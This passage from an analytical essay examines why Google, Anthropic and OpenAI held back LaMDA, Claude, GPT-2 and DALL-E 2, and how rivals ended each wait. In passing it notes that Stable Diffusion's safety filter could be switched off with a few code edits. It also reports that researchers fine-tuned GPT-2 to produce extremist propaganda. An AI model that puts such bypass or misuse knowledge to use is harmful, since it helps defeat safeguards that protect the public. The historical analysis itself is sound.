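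LaMDA was also well below human level on safety, although *LaMDA*, Google's announcement (Cheng and Thoppilan, 2022), noted that the safety and accuracy tests were deliberately difficult. The paper warns of rare bad replies that testers had not found. In a service that gave ten million replies a day, a fault in one reply in 10,000 would appear 1,000 times a day.

Google's executives may also have underestimated how useful chatbots would be. In February 2025 Dean told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had looked at chatbots "from a search perspective", in which the ideal is to be right every time. It had not quite appreciated their usefulness for other tasks, such as writing a note to a vet or summarising a text. Many employees had enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch during the pandemic, which was a hint of this wider appeal. If executives did underestimate chatbots, they would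 have thought Google had little to lose by holding them back, and every other reason for waiting would have looked stronger.

### Restraint or unreadiness

In December 2022 Pichai and Dean said Google had something similar to ChatGPT and was holding it back because it had more to lose. In April 2026, on Stripe co-founder John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint, Pichai said instead that the technology had not been ready. He called LaMDA an early version of ChatGPT, but said that in May 2022 Google had no "end-to-end version" trained with RLHF. He said the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". He added that Google may also have had a higher bar for releasing a product because it was used to measuring the quality of search results, which is closer to the restraint he and Dean described in 2022.

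The LaMDA paper supports the technical part of this account. LaMDA's developers did use human ratings, but differently from RLHF. The model generated several replies to each message and predicted how people would rate them. It discarded those whose predicted safety was too low and sent the user the best of the rest. The developers also used these predictions to select 800,000 turns of good dialogue for further training. RLHF goes further by adjusting the model directly towards replies that score well. The paper reports that filtering and further training made LaMDA considerably safer, so Pichai may have seen a less filtered version or had a stricter standard for what was tolerable.

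Each account suited its audience. The employees at the December meeting feared that Google had fallen behind, and hearing that it had similar technology would have reassured them. On the podcast, Collison was asking why the company that invented the technology had let others turn it into a product. It is more comfortable to answer that the technology was not fit to ship than to say, as Brin did, that the company was too scared. The two accounts may also describe different moments, since Pichai was talking about May and the staff meeting took place in December. The January 2022 paper predates both, from a time when Google had no rival's success to explain. It describes a program that conversed well but was not yet safe or accurate enough for Google, and it calls for more work before anyone builds finished products on it.

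It is uncertain whether LaMDA was as good as ChatGPT, because the public could not hold an open-ended conversation with LaMDA in 2022. The two were probably similar in size, since LaMDA had 137 billion parameters and GPT-3, the OpenAI model ChatGPT descends from, had 175 billion. But LaMDA's developers concentrated on conversation. When they tried it in other roles, raters found 65% of its replies helpful as a teacher and 57% as a music recommender. ChatGPT's users also asked it to draft letters and write computer code, and OpenAI had used RLHF to train it to follow such instructions. LaMDA may have been as good to talk to, but it was probably a worse assistant.

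Google showed restraint if it held back a chatbot that a competent firm with less to lose would have released. By that standard, waiting to protect its reputation or advertising was restraint. So was waiting because the chatbot made things up, since OpenAI released a chatbot with that fault and Google soon did the same.

Toxicity is harder to classify. A chatbot that regularly abused its users would be unready by anyone's standard, and Tay went wrong within about a day. Yet in August 2022 Meta, which also had a large business and a reputation to lose, opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to Americans with a warning that it might "say things we are not proud of", according to ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing*. So some competent firms would have accepted a moderately offensive chatbot. Whether they would have accepted LaMDA depends on how bad Pichai's version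 was, and Google has not published its failure rate.

Even if Google's chatbot was not ready for release, the company's own restraint may have been part of the reason. Thoppilan and colleagues greatly improved LaMDA with rated conversations that amounted to less than 0.001% of its original training data. If that was all it took, a company that intended to launch might have fixed many of the remaining faults within months. Brin said that Google had underinvested for years and had not taken the technology seriously enough. Google may therefore have lacked an RLHF version in 2022 partly because it had no plan to release one.

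How long Google held back depends on when it first had a chatbot ready to release. By the time it opened Bard in March 2023, Google had held back for 38 months if Meena was ready when Google revealed it, 22 months if LaMDA was ready when Pichai presented it on stage, and 10 months if LaMDA became ready in May 2022. If Google had nothing fit to release until after ChatGPT appeared, it held back for less than 4 months, and the public lost nothing because ChatGPT was already available. In the other cases, the delay to the public also depends on when OpenAI would have launched.

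The 38-month figure is the least informative, because Meena was much smaller and weaker than the models people adopted in 2022. Releasing it would have given the public an entertaining companion, but not a substitute for ChatGPT. There is a stronger case for a holding time of about 10 months, perhaps somewhat more. By January 2022 Google had a large model that conversed well and a working method for filtering its replies, and other firms proved willing to accept the kinds of faults that remained.

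Pichai has also estimated when Google would have launched a chatbot if OpenAI had not. At Dreamforce he suggested a few months after ChatGPT, and he later told Cheeky Pint about nine months, which would have been the end of August 2023. On that later estimate, ChatGPT's release brought Google's chatbot forward by about five months.

### The staff who left

Google kept LaMDA from the public but lost De Freitas and Shazeer, who had built it. Pichai personally asked them to continue their work, without promising to release it. They left in late 2021 and that November incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Its chatbots play famous figures such as Socrates, or stock types such as a psychologist. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, about eleven weeks before ChatGPT and six months before Bard.

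The new company released its first product to the public about ten months after its founding, although the founders' earlier work at Google had taken years. Engineers who leave a company cannot lawfully take its code or model weights, but they keep their knowledge of which methods worked and which mistakes to avoid. A rival starting from scratch would need time and computing power to learn the same things. Employers in California, where both companies are based, have little power to stop former employees from competing with them, because the state generally refuses to enforce noncompete agreements.

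Google's restraint was a reason De Freitas and Shazeer left. They told colleagues they were frustrated that they could not release their chatbot to the public. They might have founded a company anyway, since a successful start-up can make its founders very rich, but a release would have removed that complaint. By holding back the chatbot, Google helped create a competitor that could build one quickly.

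The more people know how to build something, the harder it is for a firm to contain that knowledge. The LaMDA paper, which appeared in January 2022, lists 60 authors. Two of them, De Freitas and Shazeer, had already left Google and are noted as having done the work while there. If each of the 60 had independently had a 1% chance of leaving in a given year to build a rival product, the chance that at least one would leave that year would have been 45%. The real number of potential founders was smaller, because few of the 60 could have attracted money and staff as easily as Shazeer. But one determined pair was enough to start a rival, even if most of their colleagues were content to wait.

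Character.AI ended the public's wait if "the technology" means a large language model that anyone could talk to freely. Google had declined to release one since 2020, and two of its former engineers did so first. But they had designed Character.AI for role-play, so someone who wanted help with a letter or a computer program had more reason to wait for ChatGPT. In either case, Google's decision kept one model from the huge audience Google could have given it, but others could still build their own.

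### What Google published

Rivals could also learn from Google's published research without hiring its staff. In 2017 eight researchers, including Shazeer, published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. A transformer learns how much weight to give to the other words in a passage when processing each word. Computers can do much of this work for all the words at once, which makes it practical to train very large models on very large amounts of text. Pichai told Cheeky Pint that the researchers had been trying to improve translation, and that Google immediately used transformers to help its search engine understand queries and web pages. OpenAI built its GPT models on the same design. Brin said that Google did not necessarily invest in the computing power to scale the idea up, and that OpenAI "ran with it".

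Google's chatbot papers revealed more to rivals. When Adiwardana and colleagues compared versions of Meena, those that were better at predicting the next piece of text also scored higher in conversation. Differences in predictive ability explained 93% of the variation in the scores. Any rival who read this had good reason to think that a stronger language model would also make a better chatbot, without elaborate components designed for dialogue. At least one person at a rival saw the paper before it came out. Adiwardana and Luong thank Ilya Sutskever, a former Google researcher who was by then OpenAI's chief scientist, for his comments on a draft.

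The LaMDA paper is even more detailed. It gives the model's dimensions and the composition of its training text, and explains how the developers collected human ratings and used them to filter replies. It also reports that the first stage of training took about 58 days on 1,024 of Google's specialised chips. Thoppilan and colleagues call the result "just a recipe for generating 'LaMDAs'". Google published the paper ten months before ChatGPT's launch, when the public could not yet use LaMDA.

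It is hard to tell how much these later papers helped OpenAI, which had trained GPT-3 in 2020 and already knew that large models worked. Thoppilan and colleagues cite GPT-3 as evidence for the value of scale, so Google was learning from OpenAI too. The transformer helped OpenAI more clearly, because every GPT model depends on it, but keeping it secret might only have delayed those models. When Patel asked whether such advances were inevitable, Shazeer said the ideas had felt "in the air", although some group still had to do the work.

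Shazeer, who had returned to Google by the time of that interview, said the company now publishes a little less of its work. Dean said Google's phone-camera researchers often put a new technique into the product first and publish the paper afterwards. With chatbots, Google had published its research before releasing a product, which gave competitors the chance to release products based on that research first.

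## Anthropic's unreleased Claude and OpenAI's decision to launch ChatGPT

Anthropic had few of Google's reasons for waiting. In 2022 it was a start-up of about 50 people without a famous name to protect. It also had no existing product that a chatbot could displace, so the replacement effect cannot explain why it kept its chatbot, Claude, from the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he did not want to start a race.

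### Why Anthropic held Claude back

Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research. In a 2025 CFR interview, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he and his co-founders left at the end of 2020 because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking seriously the need to build the technology safely.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, an essay from 8 March 2023, gives an early explanation of why the company held Claude back. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and "decided to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". It had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

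According to the essay, releasing a model far ahead of anything on sale shows competitors what is possible and pushes them to hurry, while releasing one that only matches existing products adds little pressure. ChatGPT narrowed the gap between Claude and what people could already use, which removed Anthropic's reason for waiting.

Anthropic could have avoided the problem by not building Claude, but it built the model and studied it privately because it believed that some dangers appear only in large models and that some safety methods work only on them. It also generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, whereas Google had published its methods and withheld only the product. But Anthropic's secrecy probably did little to hinder OpenAI, because Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3 while they were at OpenAI.

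Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Amodei told the story again in February 2026, on a podcast hosted by the investor Nikhil Kamath. He said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He considered the race under way, and Anthropic free to join it, once OpenAI had launched, but NDTV quotes him as saying that "probably the world gained a few months". He called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. This account flatters a company that markets itself on safety, but the March 2023 essay already contains its main elements.

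### When Claude was ready

In its essay, Anthropic dates the first Claude to spring 2022. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that the company finished training the chatbot that summer, about three months before ChatGPT's launch, which would put the end of training around the end of August. Amodei told the CFR audience that Anthropic had delayed its first product by "roughly six months". Counting back from Claude's launch in March 2023 gives September 2022.

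These dates may describe different stages. Developers often train a model, test it and then train it further, so Anthropic could have had a first version in spring and a much better one by late summer. Claude also may not have been ready for release when training finished. Amodei said Anthropic was not yet sure of Claude's safety properties, and Perrigo writes that the company kept testing it. Some of the wait may therefore have been ordinary preparation.

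In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman said that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022. OpenAI released it about seven months later, in March 2023. If Anthropic had needed seven months to prepare a model it trained in August, Claude would not have been ready before ChatGPT appeared. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT within two weeks of deciding to, using a weaker model and accepting that it made many mistakes. If Claude was as impressive as Perrigo describes, a firm as willing to take risks as OpenAI would probably have released it by early autumn. By that standard Anthropic showed restraint, though perhaps for only two or three months.

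### Two weeks in November

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's executives told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks. The order surprised them, according to a February 2023 New York Times column by Kevin Roose, which Khaleej Times ran as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. The staff had spent the year preparing GPT-4, which OpenAI planned to release in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. Instead, they had to update an older, unreleased chatbot that used an improved version of GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 days after the order.

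OpenAI's staff had little enthusiasm for ChatGPT before its launch. Brockman told Stratechery that the company had to pay its roughly 200 testers to use the chatbot. Nolan reports in *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'* that testers did not know what to ask it, and that OpenAI had also tried and failed to build expert chatbots. On its own podcast, OpenAI (2025) recalled that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions the night before the launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. The company still had to decide that night whether to go ahead.

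Karen Hao, a journalist who has written a history of OpenAI, reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT because its executives had heard a rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot, and they wanted to be first. Anthropic had no such plan.

Forbes gave a different explanation in February 2023, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes. It reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to concentrate on tools for particular fields. OpenAI reversed that decision in November, after those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and products such as Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August, had set off a surge of activity in AI.

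The two accounts are compatible. Forbes explains why OpenAI had a nearly finished chatbot it wasn't using and why it became willing to try it. Hao explains the hurry. Stable Diffusion had been popular since the summer, so it doesn't explain a two-week deadline in November. The approaching holidays might explain it, since OpenAI remembered them as a natural incentive to release something.

Roose's column supports Hao's general point. People with knowledge of OpenAI told Roose that some executives feared rivals would "upstage them" with their own chatbots before GPT-4 was out, and that they also wanted feedback from users. The column does not name Anthropic as the feared rival. Brockman told Stratechery that he wanted to test the computer systems that would later serve GPT-4, and he did not mention competitors. All of these motives may have been real, and an executive has little reason to volunteer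 that a rumour about a much smaller company hurried him. The evidence that OpenAI feared being overtaken is fairly good, but the evidence that it feared Anthropic in particular is thinner.

### Acting on what a rival might do

If fear of Anthropic did hurry OpenAI, then Anthropic's restraint did not slow OpenAI, because OpenAI did not know about it and had to guess what Anthropic would do.

Suppose that launching a weak chatbot early would do OpenAI 1 unit of harm, through distraction and possible embarrassment, and that being beaten to the market would do it 10. OpenAI should then launch once it thinks the chance of being beaten is above 10%. Anthropic's decision to wait may have reduced the real chance of a Claude launch that autumn almost to zero, but because the decision was private, it did not change OpenAI's estimate. In the formula for the delay, E_hold, the date on which a rival releases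 if the leader holds back, therefore depends on whether the rival knows that the leader is holding back.

A rumour can make matters worse, because it is much easier to learn that a product exists than to learn what its owner plans to do with it. Someone who sees a demonstration of an impressive chatbot will expect a launch. Members of the AI safety community have speculated that OpenAI staff learned about Claude's abilities, perhaps from such a demonstration, and that this contributed to the decision to launch ChatGPT. One person who thought this the best single explanation gave it a probability of only about 30%.

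Amodei compared his decision to a prisoner's dilemma when he spoke to Perrigo. In that game, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. If the market for chatbots worked like that, OpenAI would have launched ChatGPT even if it had been certain that Anthropic would wait.

In Hao's account, OpenAI had planned to wait for GPT-4 but changed its plan because it thought somebody else was about to launch. If so, reliable news that Anthropic was waiting might have kept OpenAI waiting as well. If OpenAI instead launched because its other projects had failed and the public wanted AI tools, as in Forbes' account, nothing Anthropic could have told it would have made much difference.

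It is also hard for a company to give rivals reliable news of its plans. Anthropic could have announced that it had a powerful chatbot and would not release it, but that would have advertised the chatbot, and OpenAI could reasonably have doubted that the promise would last. Such plans can change quickly, as OpenAI's did when it shelved a chatbot and then launched one in the same autumn.

### Costly signals

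A promise is easier to believe if breaking it would be expensive. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it fails to follow through. The paper describes four ways of creating that price:

- A firm or government can tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, for example a commitment to test its models.
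- It can sink costs at the start, for example by building large testing facilities.
- It can take on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing checks on its systems.
- It can pay reducible costs, which it bears at once but may recover over time, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

The paper counts Anthropic's decision on Claude as an instalment cost, because the company accepted losing future revenue while it waited. A firm that only wanted to look responsible would have been less willing to give up that revenue. The paper argues that by holding Claude back until another company had released something similar, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the corner-cutting that followed ChatGPT. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor of the company she helped oversee.

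Perrigo writes that many in the AI safety community saw Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back as a sign that the company put safety above money and acclaim, and that they considered Amodei more credible than other executives who gave similar warnings. Such a reputation could make a later promise of restraint easier to believe. Amodei told CFR that the decision also set the company's culture.

Anthropic's essay appeared more than three months after ChatGPT launched, too late to affect the launch. Until a firm explains why it is holding back, outsiders see only that it has no product, which could also mean that it failed to build one or plans to launch next week. Anthropic gave up an early launch in 2022, but OpenAI, the rival it most needed to reassure, could not tell that it was holding back deliberately.

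Some observers read too much into the decision to hold back Claude, concluding that Anthropic would never release the most capable model on the market. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which by some measures was the most capable. Amodei now calls the situation in 2022 a "one-time overhang", meaning that Anthropic briefly had a lead it could choose not to use. A firm that gives up revenue once shows that it was willing to do so at the time, but it is not bound to do so again.

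Anthropic has since tried to bind itself more explicitly through its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public pledge not to release models above certain levels of capability until it has strong enough safeguards. Rivals can therefore see in advance what would make the company wait. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. But the pledges are voluntary, and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that they could "easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

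Even if holding Claude back delayed the race by a few months, it is not clear that the delay was worth it. The race began anyway, and OpenAI, which Amodei had left because he doubted its leaders' attention to safety, gained the largest audience. ChatGPT also alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, and in July 2023 he was able to describe them to the United States Senate. Releasing Claude earlier might have brought that attention sooner. But waiting gave Anthropic more time to study a model that few people outside the company could use, and competitors spent a few months less under intense pressure. In 2024, Amodei said he suspected he had done the right thing, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

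### Why earlier releases mattered less

OpenAI did not expect to start a race. Before the launch, some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2023). Brockman announced a million users within five days. Two people with knowledge of the figures told Roose that after two months ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. Instagram had taken nearly a year to reach 10 million users. Willison considers another widely circulated figure for ChatGPT, 100 million, less reliable because it came from a company that estimates traffic partly from browser extensions.

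The public had been able to try related systems for months. Meta's BlenderBot 3 opened to Americans in August 2022 and flopped. In November, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific work, and took it down after three days. Character.AI had been open since September. Developers could already pay to use GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

Poor quality may explain what happened to Meta's two systems, but it cannot explain why GPT-3.5 made so little impression on the public. The host of OpenAI's podcast, who had attended a meeting about the launch, recalled that the model had been out for months and that ChatGPT scored about the same in tests. The difference was an interface that made requests much easier to word. Earlier language models were good at continuing text, so a user who wanted an answer often had to write an opening that the answer would naturally follow. With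 ChatGPT, people could simply ask. It was also free and required no programming. Semafor cites a researcher who called it a "user experience breakthrough".

But the interface alone was not enough either, since OpenAI's testers had it and OpenAI still had to pay them. The testers may have lacked examples of what to try. In an interview that Willison quotes, John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, remembered his social media feed filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT in the days after the launch. Each screenshot showed other people something they could try, which is useful with a program that can attempt almost anything and comes with no instructions. Two hundred people testing a chatbot privately could not spread examples this way. Character.AI's users could share their conversations too, but those mostly showed a fictional character talking, so they didn't show people that a chatbot could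 help with tasks like making a spreadsheet.

It is therefore hard to know what would have happened if Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022. A free chatbot open to everyone might have succeeded as ChatGPT did, but a service for a few business customers might have attracted no more notice than GPT-3.5 did. When Amodei claims that the world gained a few months, he assumes that Claude would have started the race.

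### How long the public waited for a chatbot

The delay depends on when a leader could have released a chatbot and on which product ended the public's wait. The table gives the delay for several combinations to the nearest half month, treating spring 2022 as mid-April.

| Earliest date a leader could have released | Delay if BlenderBot 3 ended the wait (early August 2022) | Delay if Character.AI ended it (mid-September 2022) | Delay if ChatGPT ended it (30 November 2022) |
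|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2021 | 14.5 months | 16 months | 18.5 months |
| Anthropic, spring 2022 | 3.5 months | 5 months | 7.5 months |
| Google, May 2022 | 3 months | 4 months | 6.5 months |
| Anthropic, end of August 2022 | 0 | 0.5 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic, mid-September 2022 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 months |

The low estimate of the delay is zero, which holds if neither Google nor Anthropic had a chatbot fit to release before ChatGPT. Pichai now says this was true of Google, and it would be true of Anthropic if Claude needed as much testing as GPT-4. Anthropic's restraint also caused little or no delay if developer access counts as release, because anyone willing to pay had been able to use GPT-3.5 for months before ChatGPT launched.

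The high figure of about 18 months holds only if LaMDA was ready when Pichai presented it in May 2021. Counting from Meena in January 2020 would give 34 months, but Meena was too weak to substitute for ChatGPT. Even 18 months is doubtful, because LaMDA's developers were still reporting serious problems with safety and accuracy in January 2022, and LaMDA could converse well but was not a general assistant.

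A delay of three to seven months is more plausible. Neither BlenderBot 3 nor Character.AI was much use as a general assistant, so it is better to measure the delay up to ChatGPT's launch. The delay was three months if Claude was ready at the end of August and Google had nothing suitable, and up to seven if Anthropic or Google could have launched in the spring. Amodei's "few months" falls within this range.

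The two companies' delays overlap, so they should not be added together. If Google could have released in May and Anthropic at the end of August, the public waited 6.5 months longer than necessary. Of the two, only Google could have ended the wait during the first 3.5 months, while either could have during the last three.

Anthropic's restraint might have caused a longer delay if OpenAI had known about it. OpenAI had planned to release its chatbots with GPT-4, which came out in mid-March 2023. Under that plan, a Claude that was ready at the end of August would have gone unmatched for 6.5 months. It went unmatched for only three because, if Hao's account is right, OpenAI acted on a false rumour.

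## GPT-2 and the image generators

OpenAI ended the wait for a general chatbot, but it had been the cautious party twice before. In 2019 it withheld its language model GPT-2, and in 2022 it put its image generator DALL-E 2 behind a waiting list. Both times, someone else released a comparable system within about six months.

### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on the text of 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening line with a page or more of coherent prose, though users often needed several tries to get a good sample. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about the model but released only a version about a twelfth of the size. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people could use the full model to mass-produce misleading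 news, spam and abuse.

OpenAI wrote that some researchers could already reproduce its GPT-2 results. It said it hoped only to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field more time for discussion.

The decision was also partly symbolic, according to a senior OpenAI employee quoted in Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis that draws on interviews with AI researchers. Staff wanted to change publishing habits before later models became truly dangerous. The employee recalled a Google blog post from January 2019 that mentioned generating realistic long articles. OpenAI assumed that Google would publish such work in the usual way, and wanted to shape the discussion first.

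In May, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-2 in stages. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million on 20 August and the full model on 5 November. Meanwhile, it let four outside research groups study the larger versions under legal agreements.

### The students who copied it

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 model and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody persuaded him not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. Google gave him most of the computing power free, through a programme for researchers.

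Leahy's model was as large as GPT-2 but performed much worse. Researchers often score language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On one standard test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model scored 109.47, according to his *Addendum*. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest version of GPT-2.

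Leahy decided not to publish it. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's head of policy, had explained the risks of misuse but had not quite persuaded him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of superintelligent AI, then told him that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that the field needed a habit of letting cautious labs take their time. Leahy did not want to become famous as the first person to break that habit.

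Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their copy on 22 August. They had no previous experience of language modelling. They started from the code for Grover, a similar model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to write and detect fake news, and changed its training task to match GPT-2's. OpenAI had said it collected its web pages by following links that Reddit users had upvoted, so the students did the same using a public archive of Reddit. They removed duplicates, very short documents and text that wasn't in English.

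*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost of training the model at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided free. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation that OpenAI's own training run cost about $43,000, so copying the model cost about as much as making it. The whole project used about $500,000 of computing because the students trained ten versions, of which the first turned out to be the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could have copied the model for under $10,000.

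The students reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Shevlane interprets their scores as showing that the copy was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version, the best OpenAI had released by then. The students' reconstruction of the dataset has stayed in use longer than their model, and people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

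### Six months of delay

If OpenAI could have released the full model on the day it announced GPT-2, its holding time was 264 days, or nearly nine months. The Brown copy ended the public's wait after 189 days, so the delay was a little over six months. Shevlane estimates the delay at four to seven months. The low end is reasonable if Grover counts, because by late May its developers had published their training code and were sending their largest model to researchers who asked by email. The high end fits the software company Salesforce's release in September of a model slightly larger than GPT-2.

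Critics had expected a shorter delay. A professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. That was about how long the work took the Grover team, which started in April and finished in late May. But not every group that could build such a model was willing to release it. On 20 August, OpenAI said that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. The Brown students published one two days later. For roughly the last three months of the delay, at least one other group had a comparable model and was holding it back.

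Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, then developing a chatbot, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger but deferred to it anyway. The chipmaker Nvidia published the code for a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 but withheld the weights, a decision the OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane argues that companies can hold back more easily than universities because their managers can block a release and their public relations staff worry about the consequences. These cases are some of the best evidence that a leader's restraint can spread to its rivals, but they also show its limits, since two students were able to end it.

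OpenAI's restraint may even have led others to copy GPT-2 sooner. The Grover team and the Brown students both wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get the access they needed, so they built their own. Leahy was attracted by the mystery, and told Shevlane that it was "much cooler to do something scary". Google's cloud division had a commercial reason to help, because each copy advertised its chips, though it asked the Brown students to release theirs quietly. If OpenAI had given more researchers access, a public copy might have appeared later.

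### Whether the copy changed OpenAI's schedule

Two days before the Brown copy appeared, OpenAI said that it planned to release the full model "in a few months" unless its partners' findings or evidence of misuse changed its plans. It released the model eleven weeks later. OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan, even though others had released larger models since August, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

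The dates support this account, but the copies could still have had some influence. The OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the final decision. Replication had affected the earlier steps too. When OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, one reason it gave was that many others could train a comparable system. The copies probably made the last step easier without changing its date much.

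### What OpenAI learned about misuse

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that some people there discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but that OpenAI saw no sign of anyone writing the code to do it. Those who discussed misuse showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. This monitoring could not have detected a skilled criminal group or a government working in private. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

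OpenAI's partners found more cause for concern. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model, since the 774-million version was already available. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it could then produce consistent propaganda for each of four ideologies.

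OpenAI also built a detector that identified the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. In August, OpenAI had said that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better. Suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones, but it would also flag 495 written by people, so about five out of six flags would be wrong.

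### DALL-E 2 and its rivals

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022 and gradually admitted users from a waiting list. Google described two similar systems, Imagen and Parti, but released neither, citing possible misuse and biases in the web pictures and captions used to train them. Midjourney, a small independent company, then opened its generator to everyone, and in August the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion.

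| Date in 2022 | Event | Months after DALL-E 2's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | OpenAI announces DALL-E 2 with a waiting list | 0 |
| 23 May | Google describes Imagen | 1.5 |
| 22 June | Google describes Parti | 2.5 |
| 12 July | Midjourney opens its beta test to the public | 3.2 |
| 22 August | Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion's weights | 4.5 |
| 28 September | OpenAI ends the waiting list | 5.7 |

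The delay was about three months if Midjourney was an adequate substitute for DALL-E 2, and about four and a half if the public had to wait for Stable Diffusion. Neither matched DALL-E 2 exactly. Midjourney was popular for its painterly style, but DALL-E 2 was generally better at following a detailed description. The true delay may also be shorter. OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waiting list in July, and caution may not explain the whole wait, since the list also spared the company from having to serve everybody at once.

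Stability AI and its academic partners could build on a great deal of published work. Image generators like Stable Diffusion learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. In December 2021, researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and the company Runway described a way to do this on a compressed version of the picture. A colour picture 512 pixels square consists of 786,432 numbers, while Stable Diffusion's compressed version has 16,384, or 48 times fewer, so training and using the model take much less computation.

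Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION, a German non-profit that had published links to more than five billion captioned pictures. To interpret users' descriptions, the system used part of CLIP, a model that OpenAI itself had released. Training took about 150,000 processor-hours, which Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, valued at roughly $600,000.

Stable Diffusion cost about twelve times as much to train as the Brown students' model, yet it arrived sooner after the system it rivalled. Its developers had published their main method four months before OpenAI's announcement, so their work was already under way. The time between a leader's announcement and a rival's release can therefore be much shorter than the time the rival spent on the work.

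### What open weights change

Midjourney ran its generator on its own computers, so it could refuse requests, ban users or close the service. If it had closed, the public would have had to wait again. Stability AI gave up that control when it published Stable Diffusion's weights. Anyone with a good home graphics card could run the program, and anyone who could edit a few lines of code could switch off its safety filter. Nobody could recall the weights, so from then on OpenAI and Google could delay public access only to what their own generators did better than Stable Diffusion.

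Open weights also matter more to some users than to others. People who wanted an illustration for a birthday card could use Midjourney in July, but those who wanted pictures that every hosted service refused to make had to wait for Stable Diffusion. A leader worried mainly about abuse should therefore measure the delay up to the first open release, even if a hosted rival has already taken its customers.

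Stability AI had also planned a staged release, offering the model on its own computers before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared. OpenAI could likewise choose the date of each step in GPT-2's release only until somebody else published the weights of a similar model.

### Whether the months were well spent

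Defenders of withholding can argue that a delay of a few months is useful even if rivals will catch up. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped that withholding GPT-2 would allow time to test for bias, to prepare for misuse and for society to adapt to large language models.

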